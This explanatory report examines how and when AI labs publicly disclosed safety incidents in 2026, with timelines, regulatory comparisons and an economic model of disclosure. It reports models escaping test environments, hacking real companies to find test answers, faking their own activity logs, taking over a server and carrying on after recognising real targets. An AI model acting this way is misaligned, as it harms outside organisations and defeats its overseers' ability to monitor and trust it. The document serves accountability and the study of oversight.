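# Voluntary disclosure of safety incidents by AI labs: how rivals influence each other and when an admission can be believed

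## What counts as a voluntary disclosure, and who it is addressed to

AI labs sometimes publish accounts of their own models doing harm or escaping their limits, usually without being legally required to. A run of these accounts began in July 2026, when OpenAI announced that models it was testing had broken out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

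A lab's account of its own safety incident is hard to judge from outside. The lab may publish out of honesty or because a journalist already has the story, and an alarming story about a powerful model can also advertise the model. Any judgement has to start with plainer facts: what happened, whom the lab told, how much choice it had, and what the law already required.

### Safety incidents

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside the limits set for it in a way that could have caused harm. The second half of the definition matters because many of the events of 2026 did little damage. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department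 website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way across May and August. The department processed none of them, but the event still meets the definition of a safety incident.

There is no agreed definition of a voluntary disclosure. OpenAI has said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended model behaviour, PYMNTS reports. In October 2026 three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines two kinds of event, according to Hoefer's summary. In a "control incident", an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator put in place. The event counts even if no one outside the company is harmed, but not if an adversary, such as someone feeding the model hidden instructions, was the primary cause. A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped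 short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

European usage is different. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The visa applications look like a full control incident in American usage but at most a near miss in European usage. Counts of "incidents" from different sources therefore can't be compared without checking how each source defines the term.

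### Four ways of telling

A lab that knows of an incident can tell the victim, a regulator, other labs or the public. News coverage often calls all four "disclosure", but a lab can do any one without the others.

A lab can tell the victim of an incident in order to limit the damage, though the victim sometimes knows first. Hugging Face detected and shut down an intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026). Reports to regulators are normally confidential. Telling other labs lets them look for the same flaw in their own systems, and can also be done privately. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, points out that EU rules do not require developers to share such lessons routinely.

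Customers, investors and voters can use a disclosure only if it is public. A White House task force declared in October 2026 that developers must "immediately disclose" incidents, but it then commissioned a process for flagging them to federal officials, so a lab could comply fully without the public learning anything.

### How free the lab was

A voluntary disclosure is a public account of an incident that no law required the lab to publish. Some accounts meet this definition even though the lab had very little choice about publishing them, so it also helps to ask what the public would have learned if the lab had said nothing.

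A lab has the most freedom over whether to disclose an incident when it finds the incident through its own search and nobody outside has connected it to the lab. Anthropic's October account included a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic detected itself before notifying the department. An account still belongs in this class if a rival's admission prompted the search, because the lab could have kept quiet about what it found.

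Once a victim has noticed an incident, the lab has less choice about whether to disclose it. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July 2026, and days later OpenAI disclosed that the breach was linked to its own models. OpenAI could have stayed silent for a time, but Hugging Face or the police might have traced the attack. A lab has even less choice when a reporter asks about an incident, because the reporter already has part of the story and intends to print it. The lab can try to shape the article or decline to comment, and it can still withhold whatever the reporter has not found.

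The lab has the least freedom when outsiders have already traced the incident to it. Researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had used a dormant German-language wiki to message each other for two months, leaving about 18,000 posts. The company confirmed this on 5 September 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (2026). The confirmation added OpenAI's own explanation, but the central fact was already public. The case also shows that the degrees of voluntariness overlap, because the researchers' publication and a Reuters investigation with two sources of its own came out together.

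A prompted disclosure is one that a lab makes only once a victim, journalist, supplier or outside researcher has revealed the incident or is about to. It is still legally voluntary, but it is weaker evidence of candour, because a lab that preferred secrecy would often have published too.

### Two lags

The detection lag is the time between an incident and the lab's finding out about it, and the disclosure lag is the time between the lab's finding out and its telling the public. They need separate names because a long detection lag suggests weak monitoring, while a long disclosure lag suggests reluctance, or sometimes only a careful investigation. In the Philadelphia case, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. Police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident, and nearly all of that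 was detection lag. In the case of the German wiki, TNW notes that Reuters established that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company said anything.

It can be hard to tell where one lag ends and the other begins. In September 2026, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, well before the attack on Hugging Face. Detecting irregular activity is not the same as knowing about an incident, but a lab that decides for itself when it went from suspecting to knowing also decides, in effect, how long its disclosure lag was.

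### What the law already requires

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has four kinds of event under that name:

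- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

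"Catastrophic risk" has a high threshold. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

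New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has almost the same definition (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The law firm Wiley highlights the Act's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of harm. Article 3(49), as summarised by Standard Intelligence, defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Two separate duties use this term. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, and Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article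 55 is the one that matters for the large labs. The European Commission (2025) treated the two duties separately in its draft guidance. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay", and the voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for this. The table compares the three regimes, using TNW's figures for the EU's fines.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
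|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| The clock starts when | the developer discovers the incident | the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief | the lab becomes aware that its model was involved |
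| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Publication | anonymised yearly summary for the legislature and governor, from 2027 | anonymised yearly summary for the legislature and governor, from 2028 | the Code has no duty to publish incident reports |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

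In all three regimes, the reporting deadline starts only when the lab learns of an incident. The deadlines don't limit how long a lab can take to detect one, and a lab that monitors its models poorly will have fewer reports to file.

None of the three makes individual reports public either, and both states exempt them from their public-records laws. A lab's public account of an incident is therefore voluntary under these rules, even when the lab had to report the same incident confidentially. That could change in New York, where the new office may consider requiring publication of information about past incidents. Both states also forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A public account can therefore have legal consequences, although many of the 2026 incidents fell far short of catastrophe.

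### Why California received no mandatory report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident they are involved in.

Most of the state's conclusion is easy to follow from the statute. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks among the conduct that can amount to a catastrophic risk, but there were no reports of deaths, injuries or damage on the scale of a billion dollars. The clause on deception is harder to apply. It excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The exclusion appears only in that clause, so it is narrower than KQED suggested when it said that the law expressly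 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated with OpenAI's permission, and METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow had testified before the investigators' report came out in late August. The faked logs look like deception aimed at monitoring, but whether they also showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgement, so the state's conclusion may be right but is open to argument on this clause.

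Confidentiality makes the wider record hard to check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI, but it may not have been required to. TNW notes that the duties in Article 55 apply once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released.

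On 7 September 2026 a European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had sent a separate report on the German wiki but did not disclose when, Reuters reported. Under a standard of "without undue delay", whether OpenAI complied depends on that date. It is also unclear which obligation the company was meeting. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, but the agents stole nothing from the wiki and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. The Commission's position is that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

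### The audiences

A public account of an incident has at least seven audiences. Victims want to know what the model took or changed, whether the danger is over and who will pay. When OpenAI made its announcement, it was still unclear whether the attack had exposed data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

Customers run the lab's models in their own businesses and want to judge whether the same incident could happen there. They care less about a single event than about the number of incidents per use. Investors are trying to estimate lawsuits, fines and lost sales. This is pressing at Anthropic, which had filed for a stock-market listing by late October 2026.

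Regulators want to find out whether the lab broke a rule and whether its controls work. They can sometimes get information that the lab didn't publish. The European Commission, for example, reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. The EU was adding 38 people to its AI Office as the July admissions came out, Fortune (2026) reported.

Rival labs read an admission to learn whether their own systems share the flaw and how the market and the authorities treat a lab that discloses. The lab's own staff can compare the account with what they saw, and they use it to judge whether management acts on warnings. The wider public wants to know whether the labs have the technology under control. KQED raised the hardest part of that question, which is how often models have gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it.

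One text cannot serve all these readers equally well. Hoefer observes that a candid report may lay out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Those details help others prevent the next incident, but they also help a plaintiff or prosecutor build a case, so a lab has reason to leave out some of the most useful ones.

### What the lab knows and its readers do not

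All of these audiences face what economists call asymmetric information, because the lab knows things they cannot observe. It has the logs, and it knows how many tests it ran, how many of them it checked for problems, and what it left out of the published account. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to cope with this imbalance by trusting companies to disclose evidence about risks while giving government bodies power to verify it.

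Outside investigators can add to a lab's own account only as far as the lab lets them. METR and Redwood Research could examine just 18 days of activity at OpenAI, from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident, Mission Local reports.

Suppose two labs each publish three incidents in a year. The first had only those three, while the second had thirty, of which it missed twenty and concealed seven. Their public records would look the same. Similarly, a lab that publishes nothing may have had no incidents, never looked for any, or hidden all those it found.

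## The admissions of July to October 2026

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of the systems behind its live services. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent carried out the whole attack by itself and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company used AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model had been used.

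At first, OpenAI did not know who the intruder was either. In a later technical report, it dated the intrusion to 11–13 July and its own detection of suspicious activity to 19 July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. When Hugging Face published its notice, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI had been affected. On 20 July it got in touch again because its internal investigation had found Hugging Face credentials that needed cancelling. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI then realised that the intruder was its own.

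OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day. OpenAI (2026) said that several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were taking an internal test of hacking ability with their usual refusals reduced. They escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and the capabilities state of the art. Before the end of the month, the commentator Martin Alderson asked whether it was a marketing stunt.

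Counted from 20 July, the disclosure lag was one day, but OpenAI had seen signs of trouble earlier. Its technical report describes agents leaving each other messages on an internal software server from May onwards. One internal team noticed some of this around 26 May, along with internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the server and shut it down. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again a day later.

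The takeover of the server was itself a safety incident. OpenAI knew of it on 5 July and described it at Black Hat on 5 August, so the disclosure lag for that event was a month. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time. It has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

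Fuller accounts followed under pressure. Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, and Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to match it. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and "a few accounts" in other tests. It added that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion. A day later it named the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser and announced the assessment by METR and Redwood Research.

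### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's post led Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the check on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. It found suspicious transcripts and halted all its hacking tests the same day, and by 24 July it had identified three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified the three victims and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests. The two victims it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

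All three incidents happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In fact the test machines were online, which Anthropic put down to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. The models went on to attack real organisations:

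- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
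- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped once its reasoning concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs to find these cases. Six runs were involved, or about one in 23,500, and in four of them Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. It was unusual for a lab to publish the number of runs searched, which is needed to calculate an incident rate. At this stage, though, the rate was accurate only if Anthropic had searched the right runs and missed nothing in them.

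In the post, Anthropic urged other labs to carry out similar reviews and commended OpenAI for publishing. It also listed differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. Anthropic said it had found its incidents through its own review, and that its models had gone through an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had broken out. It described the failure as closer to an operational one than to a fault in the models' alignment, and said the most recent of the three models had stopped by itself. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew part of this favourable interpretation.

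### The first week of August

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, made the next admission. Its *Incident Report* (2026), which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August, concerns one of its own tests. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Within about an hour it had stopped the test and isolated the machines.

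AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for the code. A human maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

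Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI also published how many times it ran each of these models. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or about 3%. These rates are far higher than Anthropic's one in 23,500, but the two tests were very different. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution.

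OpenAI published a second admission the same day. OpenAI (2026) described the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions, which AISI had reported to it on 3 August, and a separate case that Irregular had reported to it on 29 July. In Irregular's exercise, an OpenAI model broke into a real website whose name matched that of the fictional target, and found and used credentials to operate the site. This closely resembles Anthropic's Opus 4.7 case, but neither company named its victim, so outsiders cannot tell from the two accounts whether the same business was hit twice.

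OpenAI's post mentioned that Irregular had also communicated about related incidents involving "other labs" in the same testing environment. Anthropic had already gone public about its own by then, but the plural suggested that at least one more lab had something to disclose.

Meta's case came out a day later, through the press. The Information, a technology news site, reported from unnamed sources that the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company and changed its internal systems during a test by Irregular. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the break-in on Wednesday 5 August, according to a CNN report quoted in Willison (2026), *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*, a running log of such cases. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, dates The Information's story to Thursday, but Willison had linked to CNN's report soon after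 midnight on Thursday.

Meta attributed the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts. The published statements compared the incident to those at other companies but omitted the most serious detail, the changes to the victim's systems, for which the only sources were anonymous. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised by how long the labs had taken to detect such behaviour.

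### Anthropic revises its account

On 9 September, the date given by Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and changed its explanation of the first three. The fourth incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) said that its July search had used an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts, and that the agent had missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently.

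The company then searched much more widely. An automated first pass checked about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, for signs of internet access. It flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, involving seven runs in all, and no others "of similar or worse severity". The 141,006 runs in the July post were those in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, and that belief was wrong. A developer's own search can therefore be incomplete even when the developer wants to publish what it finds.

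The change of explanation matters more for judging the July post. In July Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. By September it had tested that explanation by replaying the transcripts from various points with altered evidence. Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its behavior when it was made clearer that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing and that they had acted recklessly. It wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

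The replays also weakened the most reassuring part of the July account, which was that the research model had stopped its attack in the original run. In most of the replays it continued, and Anthropic acknowledged that the original stop may have been luck. The September post reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July post had not mentioned.

Anthropic attributed both the incomplete search and the thin analysis to its wish to disclose quickly. That is plausible, since it had published six days after finding the incidents. An early disclosure can therefore be incorrect, and the first version of events is likely to be the one most people read. The September post did not cover AISI's findings about Mythos 5, which Anthropic said it would assess separately.

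### Google's three incidents

Google confirmed on Friday 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* that the model used basic methods and that the fictional target again shared its name with a real company. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Google had contacted the affected organisations and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing.

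The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) notes that Google had known about the hacks since the end of July. Google's reason for not telling the public was that the hacks did not warrant it, according to a passage of the Journal's report that Willison quotes. Google said the model had done the companies no harm and had ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that it had hacked a real company.

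This argument has some merit, because the victims knew, Irregular had fixed the fault, and three other labs had already alerted the industry to the danger. A fourth announcement would have added little that a security team could use.

It is a weaker reason for telling nobody else. Anthropic's research model had also stopped when its reasoning identified a real target, and Anthropic still published that case. Anthropic's later replays suggest that a single stop is poor evidence of how a model will usually behave, and the reports of Google's statement mention no comparable test of Gemini. Silence also left people with a false impression of which labs had had such incidents. On 6 August, about a week after Irregular had told Google, Willison listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as the labs with such incidents and joked that Gemini needed to catch up.

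### One fault, four labs

Google's confirmation led Irregular to say publicly that a single issue had caused the incidents at all four companies. Its spokesperson told Sabin that "relevant labs were notified in late July" and that Irregular had resolved all known problems on its side weeks earlier. On 31 July, when only Anthropic had spoken about the tests, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted an Irregular spokesperson praising Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency".

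Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents are largely a lesson about managing suppliers, because they all came from one badly configured test environment. They would have been mainly a lesson about what the models can do if four labs had independently lost control of four models. Because the companies disclosed the incidents separately, the public saw them as unrelated breakouts.

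That is right about the open internet connection, but it doesn't explain everything that happened afterwards. Anthropic's models encountered the same fault and behaved differently from one another. One attacked a company that it had recognised as real in its reasoning, and another gave up. The fault also lasted longer than Constantin implies by placing the incidents in May. Anthropic's go back to April, or to January if the fourth is included. Responsibility for the fault is also unsettled. Meta blamed Irregular, Anthropic treated the fixes as its own responsibility, and a person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

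The shared fault is close to a natural experiment on disclosure. The labs used the same supplier and ran the same kind of exercise, and all of them knew of the problem by the end of July, so the differences in when they disclosed it can't come from differences in when they learned of it. The table lists these cases with the others from the same period that arose in tests of hacking ability. Disclosure lags are in brackets.

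| Lab and case | Event | Known | Public | What prompted the statement | Level of detail | Reason given for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July (1 day) | the victim's notice of 16 July | post, updates, technical report, outside review | none |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | from April | 24 July | 30 July (6 days) | its own search after OpenAI's admission | each incident described, with the number of runs searched | none |
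| AISI, 19 actions | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August (7 days) | its own monitoring | post and technical report, with the number of runs | none |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | probably May | 29 July | 4 August (6 days) | Irregular's notice; AISI published the same day | a few paragraphs | none |
| Meta, Irregular's test | probably May | late July | 5 August (about a week) | The Information's report | short statements to the press | still investigating |
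| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 9 September (9 to 39 days) | gathering transcripts for METR | long analysis of the models' behaviour | none |
| Google, Irregular's test | May | late July | 18 September (about 7 weeks) | the Wall Street Journal's enquiry | short statements to the press | no harm done, and the model stopped |

Of the four labs that used Irregular, Anthropic and OpenAI each took six days to publish, while Google took about seven weeks and spoke only when a newspaper had the story. The Information's report prompted Meta's disclosure. By then Meta had known for about as long as Anthropic and OpenAI had when they went public, so it may have been preparing its own statement. Outsiders can't tell whether it would otherwise have stayed silent.

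The comparison has other weaknesses. Anthropic was in a different position from the other three because it discovered the fault and told Irregular, which then told the others. They learned of their incidents when they did because of Anthropic's search. OpenAI had already been criticized over Hugging Face and had one day's notice that AISI would publish a report involving its model, so a further admission may have damaged it less than it would have damaged Google. The harm also ranged from deleted records in one of Anthropic's cases to none, by Google's account, in Gemini's. Four companies are also too few to separate these influences.

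Most of the delay came before the incidents were detected. Anthropic took about three months to detect its April incident and six days to disclose it. It took about seven months to detect the January incident and at most 39 days to disclose it. Even Google's disclosure lag was somewhat shorter than the time the incidents had gone undetected. AISI is the one exception in the table, because its security team noticed the activity within three days. A rule that shortened only the disclosure lag would have made most of these cases public only slightly sooner.

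### What outsiders traced to OpenAI

In September, people outside the labs took the lead in disclosing incidents. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published the report on the German wiki on 4 September. According to Willison, the agents were working on a web research exercise with internet access that was meant to be controlled, and they posted messages on the wiki to help each other with it.

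A week later three of the same researchers linked OpenAI to an attack on RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. On 12 May Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team had announced that the team was dealing with a major malicious attack involving hundreds of packages and had paused new registrations. Nobody had established who was behind the attack.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sets out the evidence. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or their authors' details, and a language model appeared to have written the code. The packages also used similar tricks to fetch the same kinds of files as the wiki agents had. Willison finds this the most convincing evidence because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Many of the packages collected public documents from UK government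 websites, which would fit a research exercise. Others tried to steal users' access keys, and it is unclear whether they succeeded.

This evidence is strong but circumstantial. A label such as "oai" is easy to fake, but a shared pattern of behaviour is harder to copy, particularly in May, when the wiki activity was not yet public. On 15 September, four months after the attack, OpenAI was investigating the claim, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

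The researchers also reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. If that is true, Willison sees two possible explanations. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after two similar discoveries, or it had found the attack and chose not to tell the victim. Outsiders cannot tell whether this would be a failure of monitoring or of honesty. Either would also make OpenAI's statement of 28 July, that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, less reassuring. That statement could be accurate and still cover only what the company had looked for.

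The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites. In early October it confirmed that OpenAI agents had edited some of its wikis, tried and failed to exploit a public note-taking tool, and generated heavy traffic, including hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its databases. The edits to Wikipedia's test pages appear to have begun on 12 May, a day after the first test edits on the German wiki and the same day that Mensfeld reported the attack on RubyGems.

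OpenAI's technical report places the agents' first misuse of its internal server on 8 May, within the same few days. The close dates don't prove that the same training runs were responsible, though Willison's best guess is that most of the Wikimedia activity came from the agents on the German wiki or a similar group. The dates do suggest that an affected organisation could find traces of an incident months later if it knew what to look for. Wikimedia started looking because it had learned from other people's findings that OpenAI's agents used wikis.

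Another case surfaced in Australia. According to a report from the country's parliament that Willison quotes, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, named there as Mr Kwon, described monitoring added "since the Medicare breach". Staff could reportedly now stop training immediately if models used the internet in ways they were not supposed to. On 16 September, between the RubyGems report and Google's confirmation, OpenAI had also set itself deadlines for future disclosures.

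### Anthropic's October report

On Friday 9 October Anthropic published a report on further unintended actions by its models against outside organisations. The cases included a false police tip and attempts to fill out visa forms. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) links the report to a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems. The New York Times reported that the agents had also tried to gain access to a range of government websites, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026).

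Anthropic described the activity without naming the websites. Two people with knowledge of the incidents told the Times that the visa forms had gone to the State Department. A lab may have good reasons for leaving out a victim's name, and Anthropic had withheld names in July to protect the organisations concerned. But this omission left its voluntary report without the detail that made the case a matter of public interest, which the press supplied within hours.

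EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one of the 20 applications to May and the other 19 to August. Those 19 came after Anthropic promised, in a post of 30 July, to expand its monitoring of test transcripts, which raises a harder question about that monitoring. EconoTimes reports that the company has since revised its process for evaluating models.

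Anthropic detected July's false tip to the Philadelphia police only after it had published the results of its search through 481 million transcripts. The search either did not cover the run that produced the tip or covered it and missed the tip. The September post claimed only that no other cases were as severe as the four hacking incidents, and a false tip to the police may well be less severe. Readers would have been wrong to take the claim to mean that nothing else had happened.

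## Why silence should give a lab away, and why it often does not

Economists have long argued that, under certain conditions, a firm cannot hide a bad record by staying silent. Customers assume the worst about whatever it withholds, so every firm except the worst does better by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. If the conditions held for AI labs, there would be little need for laws requiring them to disclose safety incidents. Most of the conditions hold only in part, and the ways they fail help explain which incidents the public hears about.

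### How unravelling works

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are in it. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said there were at least three. By the same reasoning, a buyer can take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague and so gives the true number.

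The same thing can happen with labs. Suppose contracts with five labs are worth $100 million, $80 million, $60 million, $40 million and $20 million to a customer who knows the labs' safety records. If all five stay silent, the customer can't tell them apart and offers each one the average, $60 million. The two best labs can get more by publishing their records, so they publish. The customer now knows that a silent lab is one of the bottom three and offers only $40 million, which leads the $60 million lab to publish. The offer to a silent lab falls to $30 million, and the $40 million lab publishes too. Only the worst lab is still silent, so the customer can identify it as surely as if it had admitted its record.

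Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each of them but cannot falsify any. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is as unfavourable as possible, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by disclosing everything that matters. In another possible outcome, the buyer ignores every report and the salesman makes only empty ones. Milgrom rejects this outcome as unnatural because a real buyer would not ignore precise information. But an audience that dismissed every incident report as marketing would come close to it, and labs would then have little reason to write informative reports.

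The argument depends on five assumptions:

- The lab can leave things out but cannot lie.
- Everyone agrees on which records are better, and the lab wants to look as good as it can.
- Disclosure costs the lab nothing.
- The audience knows that the lab knows its own record.
- The audience draws the sceptical conclusion from silence.

The assumption about lying is less plausible for labs than for apple sellers. Grossman considers only statements that a buyer can check afterwards for free, such as the weight of a diamond. Outsiders can rarely check an incident report because the lab holds the logs. Audiences may also disagree about which records are better, since an investor may take a severe incident as evidence that a model is powerful, while a regulator may take it as evidence that the model is dangerous.

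Grossman's reasoning suggests reading a lab's exact words with suspicion, even when they are true. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had found no other incidents "of similar or worse severity". Grossman's buyer would conclude that the company had found some slightly less severe ones. This inference can be wrong, because a lab may choose such wording out of caution about what it has not yet found.

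Grossman concluded that if disclosure is free, no law needs to require it, but told readers to view this with "extreme caution" where disclosure has a cost. He also thought such a law might be useful where buyers don't know what to ask. Most of the labs' customers were in that position before July 2026, and few would have thought to ask whether a model had broken into a real company because the company shared a name with a fictional target.

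### When disclosure is costly

If publishing has a cost, a lab with a poor record may do better by staying silent. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 for the worst safety record to 1 for the best, and that the audience values each lab at the quality it expects. Every lab knows its own quality, and publishing costs 0.1 on the same scale. A lab of quality 0.2 gets 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 if it publishes. If all the labs below 0.2 stay silent, their average quality is also 0.1, so a lab at 0.2 does equally well either way. Only labs above 0.2 publish. In this example the threshold is always twice the cost, so no lab publishes once the cost reaches 0.5.

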